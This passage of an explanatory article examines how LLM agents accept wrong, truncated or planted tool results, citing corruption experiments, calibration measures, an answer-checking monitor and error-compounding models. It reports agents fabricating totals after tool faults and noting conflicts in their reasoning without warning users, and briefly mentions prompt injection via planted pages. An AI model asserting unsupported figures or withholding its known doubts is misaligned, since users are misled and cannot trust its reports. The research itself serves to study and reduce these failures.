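# Uncertain tool results and cascading errors in long chains of LLM reasoning

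## What happens between a tool call and a final answer?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email by itself. An LLM agent adds these abilities through a program that gives the model a list of tools, runs the ones the model calls, and feeds their output back as text. People use agents to search scientific databases, write software, book travel and pull figures out of company records, sometimes with dozens of tool calls in a single run.

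When a tool call fails because a server times out or a file is missing, an agent that receives an error message can react to it. A tool can also return a wrong result that looks plausible. The agent then has no obvious reason to stop, and everything it does afterwards may depend on that result.

### The agent loop

The standard pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next. An action is usually a tool call. An observation is the tool result, such as search text, a number, the contents of a file or a status message. One round of thought, action and observation is a step, and the full sequence of steps from the request to the final answer is a trajectory.

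According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model calls a tool by emitting a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Code outside the model runs the tool, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool result. This cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for another tool.

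So the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. Yao and colleagues write this as a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the agent picks its next action from a distribution π(a_t | c_t) that depends on the context alone. If o_3 is wrong, it sits in c_3, c_4, c_5 and every later context. This is why a tool result becomes a premise. Thoughts go into the context too, so a wrong figure soon appears twice, once as a tool result and once in the model's own notes, though the second appearance adds no evidence.

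An agent can check a tool result against the outside world only by making more tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) splits the state of an agent's environment into a log of past interactions, which the agent sees in full, and the state of the underlying system, of which it sees only what tools return. The agent can compare a result with earlier results, with the task and with what the model learned in training, but not directly with the underlying system.

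Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a tool result as an identifier that matches it to the request, the content, and an optional error flag. No field shows how complete or trustworthy the content is, so "15 degrees" looks the same whether it comes from a live sensor or yesterday's cache. A developer can write "rows 1 to 500 of 1,000" into the content, but the format doesn't require it.

### A truncated file

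An agent has to total the revenue in a file. The case comes from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, who broke tools on purpose to see how agents would react. In outline, the run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the file. The read is truncated and returns half the rows. The rows are well formed, and no error message comes with them.
2. The agent adds up the revenue in the rows it has and gets 32,000 dollars. The arithmetic is correct.
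3. The agent reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true figure is 48,750 dollars.

About a third of the revenue is missing, and someone who reads only the answer couldn't tell. If the agent then calculated a ten per cent commission, it would pay 3,200 dollars instead of 4,875, again with no sign of an error.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes fault, error and failure. The fault is the cause, here the truncated read. The error is the wrong state that the fault produces, here the false total in the agent's notes. The failure occurs when the system delivers something other than what the user asked for, here the false report.

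An error does not always lead to a failure. If the user had asked only for the column names, half the file would have been enough. An error can also disappear when later work overwrites it. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because one component's failure is a fault for the next. Returning half the rows is a failure of the file reader and an external fault for the agent. The agent's false report is in turn a fault for any program or colleague that relies on it.

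The agent's own first mistake is less obvious. By first mistake, we mean the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Adding up the rows was reasonable. If an earlier directory listing had shown a file twice as large as the text that came back, then the first mistake was treating that text as the whole file. If nothing in the context gave the file's length, the strongest objection is that the agent wrote "across all rows" without knowing whether it had seen them all.

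The truncated read is a silent fault, one that returns a plausible result and no error message. If the operating system had instead refused to open the file and the tool had returned "permission denied", the fault would have been loud. The agent would have had no rows to add up, and could have looked for another copy or reported that the data was unavailable. An agent can still invent a total after a loud fault, but an error message is hard to build later steps on. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long plans with many tools, found that agents never passed the text of an explicit error as an argument to a later call, whereas they treated plausible wrong values as evidence and built further calls on them.

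Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a failure in which a component delivers no output at all, and they call a failure without a warning "unsignalled". Recent work on agents instead uses "silent" for failures that come without a warning. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives a typical case, in which a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent goes on to describe "the records" as if they were complete.

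### How different tools go wrong

A tool result can be outdated, incomplete, misparsed, fabricated, or a correct answer to a different question. The likely problems depend on the tool.

- Search returns text that may have been true when somebody wrote it. It is often partial by design: the Wikipedia tool in *ReAct* returned the first five sentences of a page. It can also return a near miss. In ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on how proteins bind to DNA, Singh and colleagues found a search that returns similar matches in place of exact ones and cannot tell a molecule from its chemically modified form.
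- Code execution does what the program specifies, which may differ from what the task needs. Suppose a script reads "1.250" as one and a quarter where the file means twelve hundred and fifty. It will finish normally with a wrong total, since a success status shows only that the program ran to its end.
- Databases, and the programming interfaces (APIs) through which agents query them, can ignore part of a request. They can also serve old data: Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, mentions a cache that returns a stale value of exactly the right type.
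- A classifier returns a label such as "spam" or "benign". The label is a statistical guess, and it usually comes without its error rate. At 95% accuracy one label in twenty is wrong and looks just like the other nineteen.
- A sub-agent is a second LLM agent that does part of the work and reports back. Its report can contain any of the faults above, and also values that no tool ever returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that the rate of such inventions depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals that something failed.

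The hardest of these to detect is a correct answer to a different question. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs by sending each one an unfiltered query, a properly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection with a success status. One such count was 691 times too large. Because the count is accurate for the whole collection, nobody can tell from the response alone that the API ignored the filter.

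Some APIs also failed silently on bad requests that didn't involve misnamed filters. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested with an oversized page request returned fewer records than requested and no error, and three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose the wrong names by guessing at likely mistakes, so these figures show how APIs respond to bad requests, not how often agents send them.

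Singh and colleagues audited 15 scientific tools that agents reach through a shared platform and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the layer of code that presents the API to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The audit covered tools whose documentation already showed signs of trouble, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are overall. It is better evidence of where they occur, and in most of the confirmed cases the information was lost before the model read anything.

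### Putting numbers on doubt

For tool results, a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. The revenue file either was or wasn't read in full, but someone who has seen only the rows can reasonably put the probability of a full read at 0.9. Part of the evidence for such a number is tool reliability, the probability that a tool's result is correct for a given kind of call.

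Stated probabilities are useful if they match what happens. Calibration is that match: of all the claims an agent makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Take five made-up claims from one agent:

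| Claim | Confidence | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search text is current | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| The script parsed every date | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| The revenue total covers the whole file | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| The database applied the filter | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| The sub-agent's figure is right | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error groups the claims by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. At 0.9, two of three claims are true, a gap of 0.233. At 0.6, one of two is true, a gap of 0.1. The expected calibration error is therefore 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18, where 0 would be perfect. Five claims are far too few to judge calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated agent would get at least one of three claims wrong at 0.9 confidence about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Larger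 samples help, but Lin and colleagues point out that the measure also changes with the number of groups and where their boundaries are set.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it needs no groups. Here it is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27, and lower is better. An agent that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would have done slightly better, scoring 0.25. Most of this agent's score comes from the revenue claim, because squaring the differences gives confident mistakes a lot of weight.

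Suppose the agent had given all five claims a confidence of 0.6. Three of the five are true, so its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.24. But the confidences would be useless for deciding which result to check, since they would all be the same. The Brier score can be split to measure calibration separately from how well the confidences distinguish true claims from false ones. For the original answers, the score of 0.27 is 0.24 from the mix of true and false claims, plus 0.037 from miscalibration, minus 0.007 because the agent gave somewhat higher confidence to the group that was more often right.

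Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, whatever turns out to be true. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in units of bits. If a result is as likely to be right as wrong, H is 1 bit. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.47 bits, at p = 0.99 to 0.08, and at certainty to zero. An agent that was 99% sure it had read the whole revenue file would have had very low entropy and a wrong answer. Low entropy is a sign of confidence, and only calibration connects confidence to truth.

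### Doubt that more information can remove

Two agents can each put the chance of a correct result at 0.5 for different reasons. Suppose the first knows that its tool is connected either to a database that is always right or to one that is always wrong, but not which. It could find out with a single test query whose answer is known. The second agent already knows everything about its tool, including that it returns the right answer on a random half of calls, so studying the tool further would not improve the agent's forecast for the next call.

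The first kind of doubt is called epistemic, and more information can remove it. The second is called aleatoric, and remains however much one learns about the source. Total entropy is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy that would remain if one knew which hypothesis about the tool was true, and an epistemic part, which is the information one would gain by learning it. Both agents have 1 bit of total entropy, but it is all epistemic for the first and all aleatoric for the second. The distinction matters in practice because a missing fact is a reason to look something up, while an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant.

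Because an agent can call a tool again, the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is less clear for tool results. Lin and colleagues observe that the noise in a single result is aleatoric for the agent at that step, but a repeated query or a second source may reduce it a step later. For example, if a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from three calls is right 97.2% of the time.

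Independence is a strong assumption, and the truncated file violates it. In Kaynar and colleagues' setup, that fault persists, so a second read is also degraded. If both reads return the same half of the file, the agent gets 32,000 dollars twice, but their agreement is no evidence about the missing rows. The agent would need a different kind of call, such as one that counts the lines in the file.

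## How often do agents accept a wrong tool result?

Researchers study this by deliberately corrupting tool results and counting how often the false information appears in the agent's answer. This method doesn't measure how often agents receive wrong results in ordinary use.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator output they had made wrong by replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign.

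| Model | Best accuracy without a tool (%) | With a correct calculator (%) | With a broken calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems alone, but only 23% when a broken calculator gave it a wrong output. Models tended to copy the output and invent a justification. Part of the drop came from the prompt, because most of the best scores without a tool relied on step-by-step reasoning plus worked examples. With both of these, GPT-3.5 got 87% right despite the broken calculator, though Command-R got only 11%. With step-by-step reasoning but no examples, a short warning that the tool can be wrong raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%.

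Spotting a wrong output was easier than overruling it. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong. It judged correctly 79% of the time without any warning that the tool might be wrong. Rejections depended much more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error.

Agents have not become less likely to accept wrong tool results as models have improved, at least with web search. This may be surprising, because Gemini-1.5 lost only 7 points when it was given a broken calculator.

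### Adoption and override

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models with three tools. In each test, they took a correct tool result and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions with searches of their own choosing. Another model rewrote the relevant passages to support a wrong answer and removed the right one. The plausible wrong answers had once been true or were easy to confuse with the truth, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor. In other conditions the wrong answer was unrelated ("11") or an invented name.
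- **Sub-agent.** Agents had to summarize three documents and could ask a sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each, without seeing the text. In the plausible condition one headline claim was false. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, credited it with convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also flipped the sign in half of the problems.

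The adoption rate is how often corrupted content ends up in the final answer when the agent receives it. A high rate isn't necessarily a defect, since people give agents tools for things the model doesn't know. The override rate therefore measures adoption only on items that the same model gets right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

This example uses round numbers close to the search averages. Suppose an agent receives a wrong result on each of 100 questions and adopts 68 of those results. It could have answered 55 of the questions by itself, and it adopts the wrong result on 31 of those. Its adoption rate is 68%. Its override rate, which counts only the questions it could have answered by itself, is 31/55, or 56%. On the 45 questions it couldn't have answered, it adopts 37 wrong results, or 82%.

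| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

These figures are means over the 14 models under plausible corruption, and individual models varied widely. In search, adoption ranged from 41% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83% for GPT-5.4-nano. With the code executor, it ranged from 5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60% for GPT-5.4-nano. Muse-Glimmer's resistance to wrong code results didn't carry over to search, where it adopted 68% of the plausible wrong results. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet gave the corrupted number on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve.

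Agents were more likely to accept wrong results that seemed plausible. They adopted 12.6% of the unrelated search answers and 36.9% of the invented ones. With the code executor, they adopted 56% of corrupted numbers that kept the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign. Adoption was 13% for addition and 57% for logarithms, where a wrong value is harder to notice. Knowing the right answer gave agents only weak protection. Without a tool, all 14 models name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the corrupted search results.

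Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on four models they class as frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates were 49 to 59% and override rates were 33 to 40%. These results are better than the main test's average, but each model had one run per question and the uncertainty is large. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval on the override rate runs from 14 to 55%. The test shows that the problem persists in stronger models, but it can't rank them.

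Agents did worse on tasks that needed more than one tool. In 54 problems, an agent had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and calculate with it. Six models averaged 98 to 99% accuracy when both tools worked. When both returned corrupted results, accuracy fell to 26% with a sub-agent and code executor, and to 20% with search and a code executor. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If the two kinds of error were independent, agents would avoid both in 0.374 × 0.473 = 18% of runs, which is close to the observed 20%. The comparison is rough because some runs received only one corrupted result.

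The highest rates in the study, 94.7% for adoption and 91.9% for override, come from multiple-choice questions about long documents that a sub-agent had read and the agent had not. The override rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the answers the models "knew" were probably lucky guesses. Without the tool, the models averaged 40% on these four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

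### Doubts that stay out of the answer

Agents that adopt a wrong result have often noticed something odd first. They tended to make more tool calls when results were corrupted, especially with the code executor. The extra calls rarely settled whether a result was correct, because the corruption factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so rerunning the same code gave the same wrong number. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, such as 1, since the factor applied to everything in the output.

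The reasoning traces are more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues took runs in which an agent adopted a plausible wrong result and had another model judge whether the agent's final reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value. Qwen3-30B in its thinking mode adopted the corrupted number in 355 code executor runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of them and the correct value in 259, but none of its answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 166 of 173 such runs and warned the user in 12.

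Search traces mentioned conflicts less often, in 50% and 59% of runs that adopted the wrong result for the two Qwen models. The GPT models mentioned conflicts in only 4 to 15% of runs across both tools, but their provider releases only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit doubts. The "conflict" label is also broad and includes remarks about rounding or formatting. The correct-value figures are stronger evidence, though a trace can mention a value without endorsing it.

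Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted corrupted content included a warning. Most of these came from Muse-Glimmer, which warned the user in 53% of the search runs where it adopted corrupted content. Excluding that model, the overall rate is 1.5%.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

Every row in the truncated revenue file was correct, whereas a corrupted search result contains false information. The agent made its mistake by treating the partial file as complete. The experiment behind that example covers a wider range of faults.

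Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files and permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a way around the fault. They used nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and a retry cleared them half the time. The other six faults persisted. These were denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, malformed output, truncated data and a crashed script. Four agents attempted every compatible combination of task and fault three times, for 2,100 runs with a fault in place.

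A judge model classified each final answer as correct, an honest failure that reported no result, or a fabrication that asserted a wrong or unsupported value. "Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these cases, because an agent that reports the sum of half the rows as the total hasn't made up a number.

| Agent | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
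| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at recovery and honesty about failure are partly separate. Truncated data was the worst fault for every agent, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs overall and 27.2% even for DeepSeek. Denied permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to honest failure in 78.1%, partly because the test barred agents from changing file permissions. Without that rule, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

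The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, fault type explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, a small difference in absolute terms. A second experiment supports the conclusion better. The researchers kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault fixed and changed only the content of the tool result. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and a denial in 16.0%. They report no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so the rate after a denial is the closest figure to a baseline.

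This mechanism is called silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, doesn't retry or flag it, and bases its answer on it. Truncated or malformed data reached the agent in 609 runs. In 554 of these, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

Silent ingestion seems to explain fabrication from partial data better than the rival explanation, that an agent keeps failing, runs short of steps and makes something up. The main evidence is the experiment that varied only the content. Kaynar and colleagues also point out that agents which retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is weaker evidence because truncated data never fails visibly, so all runs with truncated data fall in the low-retry group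 and raise its rate. Among denials alone, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried.

### When a bad tool is worse than none

An agent that loses accuracy when its tool returns bad results may still do better with the tool than without it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The prompt, available actions and step limit stayed the same. In the main misleading condition, every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages.

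Call the scores in the three conditions C (clean), B (bad) and N (none). If a fraction q of runs gets clean results throughout and the rest get bad ones throughout, the expected score with the tool is qC + (1 − q)B. The tool beats having no evidence only if

q > (N − B) / (C − B).

The last column below applies this formula to their scores. HotpotQA questions need facts from several pages, and answers are scored by word overlap with the right answer (F1, from 0 to 100). FEVER involves judging whether evidence supports a claim, and GSM8K is school mathematics. Both are scored by accuracy, in per cent.

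| Task and model | Clean | None | Bad | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 0.79 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 0.55 |

The better a model does without evidence, the more reliable a tool has to be to be worth using. Llama-3.1-8B answers so few HotpotQA questions correctly on its own that almost any search tool is worth using. GPT-4o would need clean results in about four out of five runs for the tool to be worth using.

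The bad condition is extreme because the searches never return anything true. When Zhang and colleagues used wrong pages on the right topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it reached with no evidence. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were clean, it scored 39.1, recovering most of the loss. So the model does worse with search results than with no evidence when the misleading results keep coming.

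An agent can score low without accepting a wrong tool result. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.7 to 2.8 in the bad condition, where it took an average of 7.8 steps out of a maximum of 8. Many of those runs probably ended while the agent was still looking for a page it never found, so the drop reflects both accepted errors and unfinished searches.

### What reduces acceptance

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of their models. One was to compare the tool result with the model's own knowledge, another was to run a different follow-up check when the two conflict, and the third was to tell the user about conflicts. The first column below shows search accuracy when the results were correct, and the others show how often agents adopted plausible but incorrect results.

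| Instruction | Search accuracy, correct results (%) | Search adoption (%) | Sub-agent adoption (%) | Code adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Compare | 90.9 | 67.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Verify | 94.2 | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Disclose | 93.3 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 |

Comparing helped most with search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject good results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy when search results were correct fell from 91% to 72%. Verifying affected adoption less for these tools, but it didn't make agents reject good results.

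Labeling results as unreliable reduced adoption only slightly. When every search result was marked "low" reliability and the agents were told to consider the labels, adoption was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "high" and 75.4% for no label. With a numerical reliability of 0.10, it was 71.5%. Under Bayes' rule, a source that is right one time in ten should hardly change a well-founded belief, so the agents weren't treating the number as a probability. Without the instruction to consider them, labels had no measurable effect.

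Training had mixed effects on how often models adopted wrong tool results. Training on pairs of responses, one resisting a corrupted result and one adopting it, lowered adoption slightly in all three models tested. The largest drop was in Qwen3-30B, from 83.1% to 78.4%. Fine-tuning on successful runs lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption by 6 points, but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points when tool results were correct. The same method raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by 12 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it slightly in two. The training sets held only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger ones might work better.

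A simple linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell accepted correct outputs of the code executor from accepted corrupted ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 1 is perfect separation. Some of the corrupted numbers were off by enormous factors, which may have made them easier to classify. The researchers then tried steering, which means adding the "corrupted" direction to the activations while the model writes. Mild steering cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted problems from 23% to 29%. Strong steering cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. In the two other models, reducing adoption improved accuracy little or not at all.

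Another approach is to check the answer from outside. The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the run once an error has appeared and to send the agent corrections. Before the final answer goes out, it passes these checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no checkable value, the agent has to restate its result.
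3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

An objection sends the agent back for one revision instead of blocking the answer. An earlier version only prompted a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

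The full Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication was 13.4% without the fourth check, when only code judged the final answer. The full Monitor made an average of 6.4 supervision calls to the stronger model per run, for an agent that itself took 11 steps. The recalculation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task, which led the Monitor to reject correct answers. For Claude Haiku, correct recovery fell by 5.7 points while fabrication fell by 6.9 points.

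The Monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than the baseline. The Monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because no error had appeared. The final checks couldn't help much either. If the agent has half the revenue file, the rows it received do add up to 32,000 dollars, so recalculating gives the same total.

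Instructing the agent never to invent values lowered overall fabrication to 13.7%, but this too did little for truncated data, where the rate stayed at about 40%. Letting the agent reason before acting mattered more. Without it, fabrication on truncated data rose from 38% to 52%.

Even a perfect filter is limited by what the agent can do after rejecting a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted search results only when repeated queries agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the misleading results under heavy corruption, but the answers improved only a little because the agent then had to rely on its own knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, which had much less knowledge to rely on, the filter made the answers worse.

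### Is accepting the result a mistake?

Accepting a wrong tool result is often reasonable, given the evidence the agent has. A model that can't answer a question has no better option than the search result. The override rate is stronger evidence because it covers questions the model answers correctly from memory. But even then the model can't be sure that its memory is current, and Yang and colleagues often used wrong answers that had once been true. Outdated answers don't fully explain the overrides, since the override rate in search was still 54% on facts that never change.

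Deferring to a code executor is sensible in ordinary use, because when the tool and the model disagree on a multiplication, the model is nearly always wrong. Real Python interpreters almost never make such errors, whereas a model that solves 93% of problems alone is wrong on 7%. The prompt also told the agents to use the tool. When the same wrong numbers appeared in the prompt as information from the user, six models adopted 1.8% of them, against 40.2% from the tool. The two settings also differed in whether the agent had a tool at all, so the comparison doesn't isolate trust in tools, but it does show that the arithmetic wasn't too hard. Deferring to the tool still doesn't excuse an agent from mentioning that it reached a different value in its own reasoning, and the Qwen models almost never mentioned this.

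Planted search results also resemble sabotage more than accident. When a search engine fails by chance, some pages usually still contain the right answer, but here the researchers had removed it. An attacker can do something similar, for instance by planting one false claim on several websites so that a second search confirms it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a page, such as a request to send a file somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from trusting false evidence. An accidental fault contains no instructions and doesn't adapt to the agent's checks.

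There is little evidence on natural errors. Sun and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 could detect errors in 704 outputs from a simulated household robot's imperfect object recognizer and movement planner. With the best prompts, the models scored 60 to 69 out of 100 on the yes-or-no form of F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. They rejected many of the object recognizer's outputs whose mistakes didn't matter for the task.

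The harm from a 68% adoption rate depends on how often plausible wrong results occur. If one search in a hundred returned one, about 0.7% of answers would be wrong for this reason. The fault rate also determines which remedies are worthwhile. On matched questions, the instruction to compare results with prior knowledge cut adoption of wrong search results by 5.3 points but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. If each avoided adoption counts as a correct answer, which is generous because the agent may give another wrong answer instead, the instruction has a net benefit only when more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3) = 38% of search results are corrupted. Few people would keep using a search tool with that error rate. The instruction to verify conflicting results cut adoption by 4.0 points with no measurable loss of accuracy, so it makes sense even where faults are rare, provided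 the extra calls are cheap.

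## How does an early error spread through a long chain?

In most of the experiments above, the agent encountered a wrong result near the end of a short task. In a long task, the same error can affect more steps, but the agent also has more chances to notice it. Whether errors accumulate depends on how often they occur, how often the agent repairs them, and whether one error makes the next more likely.

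### Compounding and repair

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, whatever happened earlier, and the agent never repairs one. A run is free of errors after 100 steps only if none of those steps introduced one, which has probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366. After 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.00004.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length at which a run still has probability s of being clean is

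H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. So a gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, makes the manageable task ten times longer.

Now suppose that an agent with an error in its state repairs it with probability r at each step. Let e be the chance of a new error and c_t the share of runs that are clean after t steps. A run is clean after the next step if it was clean and stayed clean, or if it had an error and repaired it:

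c_{t+1} = (1 − e)c_t + r(1 − c_t).

The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover, so that e·c = r(1 − c). This happens at c = r/(e + r). The distance from that level shrinks by a factor of 1 − e − r at every step, and every run starts clean, so

c_t = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^t.

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.02, the clean share after 100 steps is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.97^100 = 0.68. With r = 0.10 it is 0.91.

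| Chance of repair per step | Clean after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| 0.02 | 0.912 | 0.683 | 0.667 |
| 0.10 | 0.937 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.10, but 0.01 that the error becomes permanent | 0.937 | 0.848 | 0.398 |

Repair hardly affects the share of clean runs over ten steps, but it largely determines that share over a thousand, because with repair the share levels off instead of falling towards zero. This happens even at a repair rate of 0.02, where an error lasts 50 steps on average. A run counts as clean at a given step if it has no unrepaired error then, even if it had one earlier. In all four rows, 63% of runs have had at least one error by step 100.

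The last row adds irreversible actions. At each step, an error still in the agent's state has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, for example through a payment to the wrong account. The agent repairs ten errors for every one that becomes permanent, yet after 1,000 steps only 40% of runs are clean. The share of clean runs stayed level earlier only because repair was assumed to be always possible.

The model also overstates the chance of repairing old errors, since it treats an error from 50 steps ago as no harder to repair than a new one. In practice, an agent may have copied the old error into its notes, a file and a message to a sub-agent, and fixing one copy leaves the others. For silent faults such as the truncated revenue file, r can be close to zero, because nothing in the file would prompt an agent to look at it again.

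Finally, the model takes the number of steps as given. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length of a task from the length of a run. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions an agent takes. A simple task is still short if an agent takes 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one part. So when longer runs contain more errors, the errors may be the reason the runs are longer.

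### Do agents have a half-life?

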